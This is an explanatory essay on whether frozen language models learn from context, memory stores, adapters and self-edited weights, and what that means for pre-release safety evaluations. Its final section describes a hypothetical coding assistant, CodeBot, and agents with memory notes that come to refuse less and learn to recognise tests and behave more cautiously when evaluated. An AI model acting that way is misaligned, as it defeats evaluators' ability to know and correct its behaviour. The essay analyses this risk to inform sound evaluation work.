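Under the parameter definition, it doesn't matter whether examples teach a task or only identify it, because a frozen model doesn't learn even if it works out a completely new rule. Fine-tuning may sometimes only bring out an ability that pretraining had already produced, but it would still count as learning. People who say that a frozen model "only retrieves" what it knows are therefore using a different definition, one that requires acquiring something new, and they should apply it to fine-tuning too.

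The strict definition that Min and colleagues considered requires a model to capture the rule in the examples. By this definition, it is reasonable to say that many small models are not learning when they do familiar tasks. This is much less plausible for large models, which can follow flipped labels and use arbitrary symbols. It is still unclear how far large models can go beyond recombining what they already know, partly because it is hard to prove that a task is new to a model trained on so much text. Whether a model learns in this strict sense probably depends on the model and the task, so it can't be settled by whether the weights are frozen.

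## What adaptation without weight changes may be unable to do

Even if frozen models can learn rules from examples, they may not be able to learn a whole new field that way. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for this doubt in 2026. He reserves "real" continual learning for systems that have both an algorithm for choosing the next action and one or more update rules that permanently change adjustable parameters to improve later actions or predictions. His examples are the Deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games; AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself; and the human brain over a lifetime.

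This definition is stricter than ISO/IEC's because it requires the change to last and to help. Byrnes picked these examples because such systems can start out knowing nothing and reach expert level, building on what they learned before, and can work out things nobody has shown them. He says no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

Byrnes doesn't mind if other people call saving facts to a database "continual learning". His claim is about what a system can do without changing its weights, so it could be true even if a frozen model learns by most of the definitions discussed so far.

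### Linear algebra for a model that has never seen it

Byrnes's thought experiment starts with a model trained on text from which someone has removed linear algebra and everything derived from it. The experimenter puts linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and asks difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, however much it wrote before answering. His argument has three steps:

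1. **New concepts build on one another.** A reader who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand matrix multiplication, and without matrix multiplication can't understand eigenvectors.
2. **One pass through the model has limited serial depth.** Each block of a transformer can use what earlier blocks worked out, but never what later blocks did, even at earlier positions in the text. The model can work on many things in parallel, but the number of blocks limits how many it can work out one after another.
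3. **Each pass meets the context afresh.** After the model writes a token, the next pass starts again at the first block with the same weights. The model's notes are just more text, which in effect makes the textbook longer.

Byrnes concludes that no context could enable this model to understand eigenvectors within one forward pass. He thinks writing more tokens won't help, because each token comes from one pass.

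For example, suppose a course covers vectors, linear combinations, bases, linear maps, matrices, matrix products, determinants, eigenvalues, eigenvectors and diagonalisation, in that order. If a model needed ten blocks to work out each concept (an invented figure), GPT-3's 96 blocks would be enough for the first nine but not for diagonalisation.

A human student with the same books might need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she studied, and sentences that had meant nothing to her would start to make sense. Byrnes adds that sending her notes back to her earlier self wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still have to learn the concepts.

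### Whether writing things down removes the limit

Critics replied that generated tokens carry information from the last block back to the first. A model with L blocks that writes T tokens can therefore do up to about T × L steps in series. In the invented course, it could work out the first nine concepts, write down an explanation of eigenvectors, and use that explanation to start on diagonalisation.

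A token carries little information, though. A choice among 50,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 16 bits, whereas GPT-3 has 12,288 activations at each position. The model can write many tokens, but its early blocks then have to recover the meaning from the words.

The critics also pointed to the key-value cache, which can affect the prediction of the next token much as updated weights would. If the model writes a good explanation of matrices, the cache entry for its final full stop might come to represent the whole idea, and later passes could use that entry instead of working out the idea again. But each block's part of the entry reflects only the processing done by the blocks below it. The first block's keys and values therefore come almost directly from individual tokens, and only late blocks can read the results of deep processing.

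Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, so it is unclear why the model's own would work better. One critic suggested that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early blocks, try several, and notice when one isn't helping. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this and would fail the linear algebra test.

The third step of the argument seems too strong. A note that states the result of a long calculation is only more text, but it means the model doesn't have to repeat the calculation on the next pass. A model could probably check whether a given vector is an eigenvector of a given matrix by writing out the multiplication, even if the idea were new to it. It is less clear that notes could help it notice that a problem about, say, vibrating bridges is an eigenvector problem. People seem to need practice to recognize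 such problems, and the skill is hard to write down as a procedure.

The depth argument also doesn't show that weights have to change, because a recurrent network with fixed weights can feed the results of deep processing back to its first layer without turning them into words. Byrnes accepts that a network whose state holds a billion numbers could in principle imitate a learner with a billion weights, but he doubts that training would ever produce such a network or that it could run without enormous extra computation. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's digit classifier shows that this kind of imitation works on a small scale.

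### Learning to learn, or copying a learner

Byrnes also argues that a model can't acquire this kind of learning by imitation. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a Deep Q network as that network improves over a million iterations, and the transformer's weights are then frozen. To keep improving as the Deep Q network would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to that network's weights using only its own activations. Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a few such changes, but argues that it can't imitate millions that build on one another.

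Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, seems to contradict Byrnes. They trained a transformer on records of reinforcement-learning agents improving at tasks, and reported that the frozen transformer could then improve at a task by trial and error within its context. Byrnes thinks this and similar work fails to distinguish learning *how to learn* from learning the strategies the teacher eventually found. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video-game boss, and then beats it in two, has learned how to beat that boss but hasn't become a better learner.

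In the discussion of Byrnes's argument, one critic cited a later experiment in which a frozen transformer appeared to overtake its teacher within 31 episodes. But the transformer's training data skipped episodes, so the teacher must have played for much longer than the graph showed and may have eventually reached the same scores. The critic conceded that the graph was inconclusive. Byrnes proposed a clearer test in which recording stops while the teacher is still improving, to see whether the transformer outperforms the best play in its training data.

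He says that nobody has ever demonstrated reinforcement learning in context in the sense that matters, where a system works out how to do complicated things it has never been shown. Wang and colleagues had already demonstrated it in a weaker sense with their slot-machine network, which had no teacher to copy, but choosing between two machines is much simpler than inventing a strategy.

### Models trained only on old text

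Nobody seems to have run the linear algebra experiment. The closest experiments use models trained only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford tested whether models trained on such text could write Python programs after seeing a few Python functions in the prompt, and gave each model 100 attempts at each problem.

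The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

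This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but it is weak evidence for his view. The models were given a few examples and no textbook, and they were less capable than GPT-3, which was already six years old. A stronger model that had a Python manual and was allowed to reason at length might do much better.

Other projects of this type don't isolate the effect of context. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's knowledge of historical events, not its ability to pick up a new field. The model in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was first trained on text written before 1900 and was asked to explain observations that the physics of the time could not, such as the photoelectric effect. But its developer had also trained it on such problems with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tests whether models can discover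 zero, but only after their weights were trained on arithmetic problems without any zeros.

### New material for ordinary models

Experimenters can also invent a field instead of removing one from the training data. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that models were unlikely to have seen, including the legal system of a fictional country and a new programming language. Each context took about 20 hours to prepare. The 1,899 tasks based on these contexts require a model to apply the material, for example by deciding a case under the fictional laws.

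Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. On tasks that required finding patterns in data or working within a simulated environment, the average was 11.8%. In a separate test without the contexts, the score was below 1%. So the contexts helped, and by Mitchell's definition the models learned from them, but the models still failed most of the tasks. All ten are now well behind the best available models.

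It isn't clear that the models failed because the concepts were too deep. Dou and colleagues found that many errors came from ignoring information in the context, and that weak instruction following and trouble reasoning over long texts also contributed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 requirements related to these tasks and traced 71.6% of them to explicit statements in the task or context. A model that fails such a requirement may have overlooked the statement rather than failed to understand it. The paper also tested twelve methods for helping models use their contexts, which did little better than giving the model the whole context.

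The contexts average about 10,400 tokens, much shorter than a textbook, so they probably contain fewer layers of new concepts than a linear algebra course. Failure on these tasks is evidence against the view that frozen models already learn well from context, but success would not have refuted Byrnes.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, often found that models used facts more flexibly after reading them in a prompt than after fine-tuning on them. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts in both ways and tested what it could infer from them. One might expect the opposite result if understanding has to be in the weights.

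One test used 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and the model had to name these celebrities from their descriptions. With all the descriptions in its context, the model got nearly every question right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got almost none right, because it always chose names that had followed descriptions in training. Without fine-tuning or the descriptions in context, it performed at about chance.

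Lampinen and colleagues also built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The model might read that "gruds" are "abmes" and that "abmes" are "rony", and have to infer that "gruds" are "rony". Overall, the model did better with the facts in its context than when fine-tuned on them, but only slightly better on categories for which it was given a single fact.

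In other cases, fine-tuning did as well or better:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | Fine-tuning beat context on some tests, including syllogisms |
| Celebrity names replaced with nonsense | Performance from context fell considerably |
| Fine-tuning on the facts plus inferences that a model had drawn from them in context | Often better than context |
| An invented procedure similar to taking derivatives | Context was better with few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving with more |

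The drop with nonsense names fits Byrnes's view fairly well. It suggests that models use a long context best when their training has already covered some of the subject matter, and a new field is full of unfamiliar terms. But the results with nonsense categories show that models can still draw inferences about things that were absent from their training.

Results with formal languages also favour fine-tuning in one respect. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial grammars to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gave fine-tuning and in-context learning the same example strings, numbering from 1 to 1,024. They tested whether a model assigned higher probability to new strings that followed the grammar than to slightly altered strings that broke it.

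Fine-tuning worked better than learning from context on the grammar in the examples, although a few models did almost as well from context. On other grammars the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when the new grammar was close to the original. Results from context varied a lot between models and even depended on which tokens made up the strings, while fine-tuning brought different models to similar scores.

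*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why older studies disagree. Many had compared small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones. When Mosbach's team used the same models for both methods, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models could also generalise well to unfamiliar data.

So putting information into the weights isn't enough to produce understanding, and a model can draw inferences from information that is only in its context. But these experiments test single facts, short chains of inference and small grammars. None requires a model to master a long series of new concepts, each needed to understand the next.

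### Whether longer contexts could be enough

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this question with Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Patel also raised an objection from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. As Patel paraphrased it, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Patel was not sure that Sutton would put it that way. The objection is about how much training models need and doesn't directly address whether a long context could replace weight updates.

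Patel's own doubt comes from trying to use models in his work. He said a model might do a "seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from a transcript, but he had no way to help it improve over months as he could with a human editor. He suspected that programming was a special case, because a codebase serves as external memory, which most jobs lack. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had blamed the slow spread of AI through the economy on missing capabilities, quoting Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly.

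Amodei replied that "there's real learning that happens in context", and described it as a little weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job. He said a million tokens could take a person days or weeks to read. He thought broad training and learning in context might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He treated continual learning by a single model as a separate problem. He saw a good chance of solving it within one or two years, and named longer contexts as one possible solution.

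Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Amodei as saying in August 2025 that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the more modest prediction that better notes and longer contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

Patel objected that people notice models getting worse with very long contexts, and asked about contexts of 10 or 100 million tokens, which might hold six months of work. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said the decline could occur when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later handles. The engineering would be considerable, since 100 million tokens would fill the cache of a model with GPT-3's dimensions with about 236 trillion numbers, more than a thousand times its number of parameters, though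 newer designs store less per token.

Longer contexts would not satisfy Byrnes even if the engineering worked. Amodei's argument is about how much a model can read, while Byrnes's is about how many new ideas it can build on top of one another, and more room for text doesn't obviously help with that. Most of what an editor learns about Patel's tastes probably doesn't build on itself the way linear algebra does, so Amodei could be right about the editor and Byrnes about the new science.

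### Long tasks and new mathematics

Meanwhile, models have become able to do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people 27 hours. A person doing such a task usually has to learn something, such as how an unfamiliar codebase works.

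Byrnes had already answered this point when critics raised it about eight-hour tasks. He argued that a person who had spent a century reading code day and night could do those tasks by combining familiar things in new ways, without learning anything new. He may well be right about many software tasks. But his argument also means that long tasks aren't evidence against his view unless someone shows that they require new concepts. And finding out how a particular codebase works is learning by Mitchell's definition, even for someone who has seen thousands of others.

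Twenty-seven hours is still short compared with the time people need to master a field. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in late 2028. Success on tasks of that length, particularly in research, would be harder to explain by saying that the tasks required no new understanding.

Recent mathematics is a harder test than software. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

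A long proof relies on intermediate results established earlier in it, and when the proof is new, some of those results can't have been in the training data. So frozen models can build on new results that exist only in their context, far enough to solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. This counts against any version of Byrnes's argument in which each pass has to work everything out from scratch.

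The local smoothing result doesn't show that a model could have done this without knowing the field. Mathematicians had published on the conjecture, which is about waves, for 35 years, so the concepts needed to state it were almost certainly in the weights. A new theorem can be a new combination of old concepts. Better evidence might come from proofs in which a model defined a new concept partway through. Mathematicians could then check how much of the later reasoning depends on that concept, and whether the model went on to define others in terms of it.

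The linear algebra experiment would still be the most direct test, and it should include a second copy of the model fine-tuned on the same textbooks. If only the fine-tuned copy could answer the difficult questions, that would support Byrnes's claim that the understanding has to be in the weights. But ordinary fine-tuning did so badly with the fictional celebrities that both copies might fail. In that case, changing the weights would not be enough either.

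## How long adaptation lasts in context, memory stores and weights

How long an adaptation lasts depends on what people and software do with the context, memory store or weights that hold it. In the linear algebra experiment, the experimenter could delete the textbooks from the first copy's context, and could just as easily delete the second copy's fine-tuned weights. Either copy of the model would then lose what it had picked up.

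An adaptation can last without changing the weights. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave models a file of notes that the software carried from one question to the next. Weight changes can also be temporary. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the examples in a single puzzle, had it answer that puzzle with the altered weights, and restored the original weights before the next one.

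| | Brief | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the weights | GPT-3 uses "farduddle" until the conversation ends | Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps notes for later questions |
| In the weights | Test-time training changes weights for one puzzle | Fine-tuning changes weights until the next update |

The cases in the right-hand column count as learning under definitions that require a lasting change, and those in the bottom row count under the parameter definition, so the definitions differ on the top-right and bottom-left cells.

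### How an agent uses its own notes

Memory stores matter most for agents, which are models that software runs in a loop so that they can take actions such as clicking on web pages. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a fairly simple design. Suppose a shop owner asks such an agent which customer placed the most orders last year (the details of this example are invented):

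1. The agent opens the list of orders, counts those on the first page and names the wrong customer, because the list has twelve pages.
2. A language model reads the record of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure. Nobody gives it the right answer, so the label can be wrong.
3. The model writes a note with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself, which is to check for further pages before counting.
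4. The software adds the note to the memory store.
5. A week later, the owner asks which product customers returned most often. The software searches the store for past tasks similar to this request and puts their notes in the agent's instructions.
6. The agent goes through every page before it counts.

The weights are the same in both weeks, and only the text in the context differs. If someone deleted the note, the agent would probably make its old mistake again.

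ReasoningBank only adds notes. Dynamic Cheatsheet also lets the model revise or remove them after each question. A third system, ACE, from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), stores short, separate items and counts how often each one helped or misled the model.

### Gains with unchanged weights

All three systems improved performance on difficult benchmarks. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students. AppWorld tests agents on simulated apps, and WebArena tests them on websites.

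| System | Model | Task | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | GPT-4o | Game of 24 | 10% | 99% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Game of 24 | 12% | 14% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2024 | 23% | 50% |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% |
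| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7% | 46.3% |

GPT-4o made the largest gain because it found early that a short Python program could try every combination of the four numbers. It saved the program and reused it for later puzzles. With the same instructions and an empty memory, it solved only 19% of the puzzles, so most of the gain came from the notes. GPT-4o could evidently write such a program already, so the saved program mainly spared it from rediscovering the idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and hardly improved.

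Suzgun and colleagues found that smaller models such as GPT-4o mini also benefited little. These models got so few answers right that their notes filled with flawed strategies, which they were bad at correcting.

ACE tests fairly directly whether lessons carry over to new tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 59.4% on test tasks using notes that ACE had built on separate practice tasks. It scored almost the same when ACE also updated the notes during the test. The baseline was 42.4% in both cases.

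### How stored lessons go bad

Text in a file doesn't fade, but the software that maintains the file can ruin it. Zhang and colleagues describe a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld in which the model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. ACE avoids such collapses by changing a few items at a time.

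Notes can also be wrong from the start. On two financial tests, Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's average from 69.1% to 65.4% when the model didn't find out the right answers, and raised it to 71.8% when it did.

A wrong note can mislead an agent for as long as it stays in the store. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents "dreaming", in which Claude reviews its memory between sessions, as a way to organise that memory and correct mistakes. In one experiment, while playing the video game Pokémon Red, Claude had noted the wrong location for a building near a cave. According to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the research, Claude kept misjudging its position and retracing the same route. During dreaming, it checked the note against the record of the game and corrected it. Claude then got through the cave, while a version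 that kept the wrong notes never did.

Lessons can also accumulate over many sessions. In another experiment that InternetUA describes, Claude worked through about 350,000 of a company's internal documents and built a set of linked notes over 128 sessions. Its accuracy on 25 test questions rose from 13% to 48%.

*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains how Anthropic defines "agent memory". The term means knowledge from experience, including what Claude keeps between sessions. It excludes three other kinds of learning: changes to the weights, in-context learning, and compaction, in which Claude summarises earlier turns so that it can carry on in a new context.

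### Changing the weights for one puzzle

Akyürek's team tested temporary weight changes on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The team made practice tasks from these pairs by holding one back for the model to predict from the others. They made more tasks by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, up to a limit of 250. The model trained briefly on these tasks before answering the real puzzle.

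Training every weight for each puzzle would be slow, so the software trains a LoRA adapter instead. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, scaled by a constant α:

W′ = W + αBA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with eight columns in B and eight rows in A holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

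With test-time training, a one-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on similar puzzles improved from 5% to 29% accuracy on 80 puzzles. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the full public validation set. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt to 57.8% with test-time training on those examples. The model had the examples in its context either way, so this is some evidence that changing the weights can help beyond what context alone provides.

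Keeping one adapter for all tasks would not necessarily be better. Akyürek and colleagues found that a single adapter trained on all the ARC puzzles solved seven fewer puzzles than separate adapters did, although sharing one adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard.

### Turning a document into an adapter

Context distillation moves the contents of a prompt into a model's weights. One copy of the model answers questions with a document in its context, and a second copy is trained to give the same answers without the document. Doing this separately for every document takes a lot of time and memory.

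Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, a paper from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, train a second network to take over this work. It reads the activations that a document produces in the frozen model and puts out an adapter:

θ_c = θ + H(c)

Here c is the document, H is the second network and θ_c is the adapted model. H is trained once, on a large collection of documents. It can then convert a new document in less than a second, with no further training and no change to θ.

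On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. Keeping a 128,000-token document in context took more than 12 GB of extra memory, while the adapter took less than 50 MB. In another test, the model had to recall a four-digit number from a long document. It could normally handle 8,000 tokens, but with adapters its recall was nearly perfect up to 40,000.

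The adapter lasts as long as someone keeps the file. A product could attach it for one question or for years. Charakorn and colleagues also show that the same kind of network can produce a compressed key-value cache instead of an adapter, so engineers can choose whether to store the document in what they call parameters or state.

### Moving recent experience into slower weights

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Google's sleep framework for models that keep learning after release. Some version of the paper has been public since September 2025, and Google Research published a blog post, *The sleep framework*, in October 2026. The framework builds on Hope, the design whose blocks update at different rates. While awake, the system takes in new text and its faster blocks adapt. During sleep, it receives little or no new input and goes through two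 stages.

First, the system switches on unused parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster parameters have picked up. Using new parameters leaves the old ones in that block intact. Then the model "dreams" by writing practice material for itself and training on it, with reinforcement learning rewarding material that improves its performance. Google's dreaming therefore changes the model's weights, while Anthropic uses the same word for a process that edits Claude's notes.

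The researchers tested how well the model could answer SQuAD questions without seeing the passages again:

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect, and most of the improvement came from dreaming. This fits the finding of Lampinen's team that fine-tuning works better when the training text also includes inferences drawn from the facts.

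In another test, models studied two languages they hadn't seen in pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, translation quality largely fell back to its original level once the model had studied both. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse still on at least one of the languages. A version of Hope with three rounds of consolidation translated nearly as well as when it studied each language alone. What a model stores in its weights can therefore be lost when it learns something else, unless the training method is designed to prevent this.

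### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model change its weights without training. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a Python program that could read and replace its weights. The program blocked gradients and optimisers, but the model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits.

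One tool available to the model weakens what a weight matrix W writes in a chosen direction u, where u has length one:

W′ = W − α u uᵀ W

If α is 0.5 and W's output would have been 4 in that direction and 3 at right angles to it, the edited matrix reduces the 4 to 2 and leaves the 3 unchanged.

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had not seen. Many of its earlier failures came from running out of tokens before finishing an answer. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The model ran out of tokens on fewer answers after the edit, so it may have become better at finishing them without knowing any more mathematics.

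An edit stays in the weights until someone replaces them, but these edits did not build on one another because every session started from the original weights. The model also withdrew its changes in five of the first eight sessions. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a system in which edits do accumulate. The system tries each edit on a copy of a small model and keeps it only if the copy solves enough more practice questions, without doing worse on either of two batches. The next edit then starts from the new weights.

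Self-editing resembles the engineer's hand edit, which most definitions did not count as learning, but here the model chooses the change in response to the results of its own practice. Mitchell's definition would count a successful edit as learning, and Lövdén's probably would too. The editing model is itself frozen during the session, though, so what it finds out about its mistakes stays in its context until it writes new weights into the edited copy.

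### Comparing the places that hold a lesson

For someone who runs a deployed model, these places differ in more than how long they keep a lesson:

| Place | Inspection | Deleting one lesson | Capacity | Risk to earlier abilities | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Anyone with access can read the text | Easy | The length of the context | Ends with the conversation | One conversation |
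| Memory store | Anyone with access can read the notes | Easy if no other note repeats it | Very large, but only retrieved notes help | Bad notes mislead the model while loaded | Everyone whose agent uses the store |
| Adapter | Mostly by testing the model | Easy if the adapter holds nothing else | Limited by the adapter's size | Ends when the software removes it | Everyone for whom the software attaches it |
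| Main weights | Mostly by testing the model | Hard | Large, but shared with everything else | Training can damage old abilities | Every user of that version |

Zhang and colleagues point out that people can read notes and remove particular ones, for example because they are out of date or privacy law requires it. This is an advantage over weights, but deletion is harder once the model has used a note to write others. A dreaming process could also recreate a deleted lesson from old session records unless someone deletes those too.

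Capacity is harder to compare. A memory store can hold more text than any model could read at once, but more notes are not always better. In the Pokémon experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept 413 files and won one badge in about 10,000 steps, while Claude Fable 5 kept ten files and won four. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so the notes probably explain only part of the difference in badges.

The main risk of writing to the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys a model's earlier abilities. Self-editing can be even more destructive. When Fan and colleagues gave a nine-billion-parameter model the same tools, it submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

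How many people a lesson reaches depends on how the product is set up. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced scheduled dreaming, which has been available to developers since May 2026. Sessions in Claude Managed Agents start afresh by default, but developers can add a memory store that belongs to a whole workspace, according to the guide *Claude Managed Agents*. A lesson from one session can then reach other people's sessions in the same workspace.

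### What survives a rollback

A developer who keeps old copies of a model's weights can completely undo any later training by loading one of them, provided the model runs only on the developer's computers.

Notes can be harder to get rid of because they are ordinary text. Users can copy them into another product, and a different model can read them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) tested contexts built with strong models on weaker ones. The contexts lost some of their benefit, though less than with other methods. An adapter is less portable because it consists of changes to one set of weights.

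Suppose a developer finds in June that a May update to the weights gave an agent a bad habit, and restores the April weights. The notes the agent wrote in May are still in the memory store. When the software next retrieves them, the April model will read them and may pick up the habit.

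## Evaluations and laws that assume the deployed model does not learn

Suppose the April model passed a set of safety tests before its release. After the rollback in June, it has the same weights as when it was tested, but it now reads notes that did not exist then. Do the April results still apply? Developers, government institutes and regulators all rely on tests done before release, so it matters why they expect the results to remain valid.

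### From fixed weights to lasting test results

One clear statement of the reasoning is in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a blog post. On this account, developers train a model, freeze it, have it evaluated and then deploy it. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer keeps the model's weights fixed while people use it.
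2. The model therefore does not learn from its users.
3. The model that people use is therefore the model that evaluators tested.
4. The test results therefore hold until the developer next updates the model.

The post warns about future models whose weights change in use. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, it could learn exploitation techniques from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It could refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose. It could also learn to recognise the style of formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. The evaluators' report would then no longer describe CodeBot accurately.

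A post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count memory and retrieval as learning, because they leave the weights unchanged. In support, it points out that people can delete a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good reason to prefer stored documents once someone has found a problem, but it doesn't show that the test results hold before anyone notices the harmful document.

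### Two meanings of "learn" in one argument

Learning has to mean a change in parameters for fixed weights to show that a model doesn't learn. But the tests measure behaviour, such as whether the model refuses to write malware. To conclude that the results still hold, we need "does not learn" to mean that use doesn't change how the model responds, which is closer to the behaviour definition.

| Meaning of "learn" | Do fixed weights show that the model doesn't learn? | If the model doesn't learn, do the test results hold? |
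|---|---|---|
| Its parameters change | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Experience changes how it responds | No | Yes, if users make the kinds of requests that testers made |

The argument is not sound under either meaning of "learn". Restating it without that word (the weights are the same, so the model is the same, so the results hold) doesn't fix it, because "model" is also ambiguous. It can mean the weights, which are the same in testing and in use, or the product people use, which may also load notes. Evaluators who received only the weights never tested that product.

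All three of CodeBot's problems could arise with frozen weights and a memory store. The software could save exploitation techniques from its conversations with security researchers. It could save a note that this team's requests for attack code have always been legitimate, and the model might then refuse fewer of them. It could also save a note that formal, systematic questions usually come from testers. The evaluators' report could be just as out of date for anyone whose sessions load these notes.

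Stephanie Chan made a similar point about agents that keep learning after release in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. She said that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static base model and do not suit models that keep changing. A frozen model with a growing memory store does have a static base model, so techniques that require only that will keep working. But a technique that relies on the whole agent behaving as it did in tests could fail today, before anyone deploys a model that updates its own weights.

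### What freezing the weights does guarantee

The argument is better made without mentioning learning. A frozen model is a fixed function from contexts to probabilities of outputs. If evaluators test it on enough contexts, they find out what it does, and nothing that happens after release can change how it responds to those contexts.

We can make this more precise. Let h(c) be the probability that the model does something unsafe when its whole context is c, including the user's request and any notes. The rate of unsafe behaviour in tests is the average of h over the test contexts, and the rate in use is the average of h over the contexts that arise in use. Because the weights are frozen, h is the same function in both, so

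|rate in use − rate in tests| ≤ d(T, U)

Here T and U are the distributions of contexts in tests and in use. The distance d(T, U) is the largest difference between the probabilities that T and U give to any one set of contexts. If testers use contexts much like those that come up in practice, d is small and their results also apply to the model in use.

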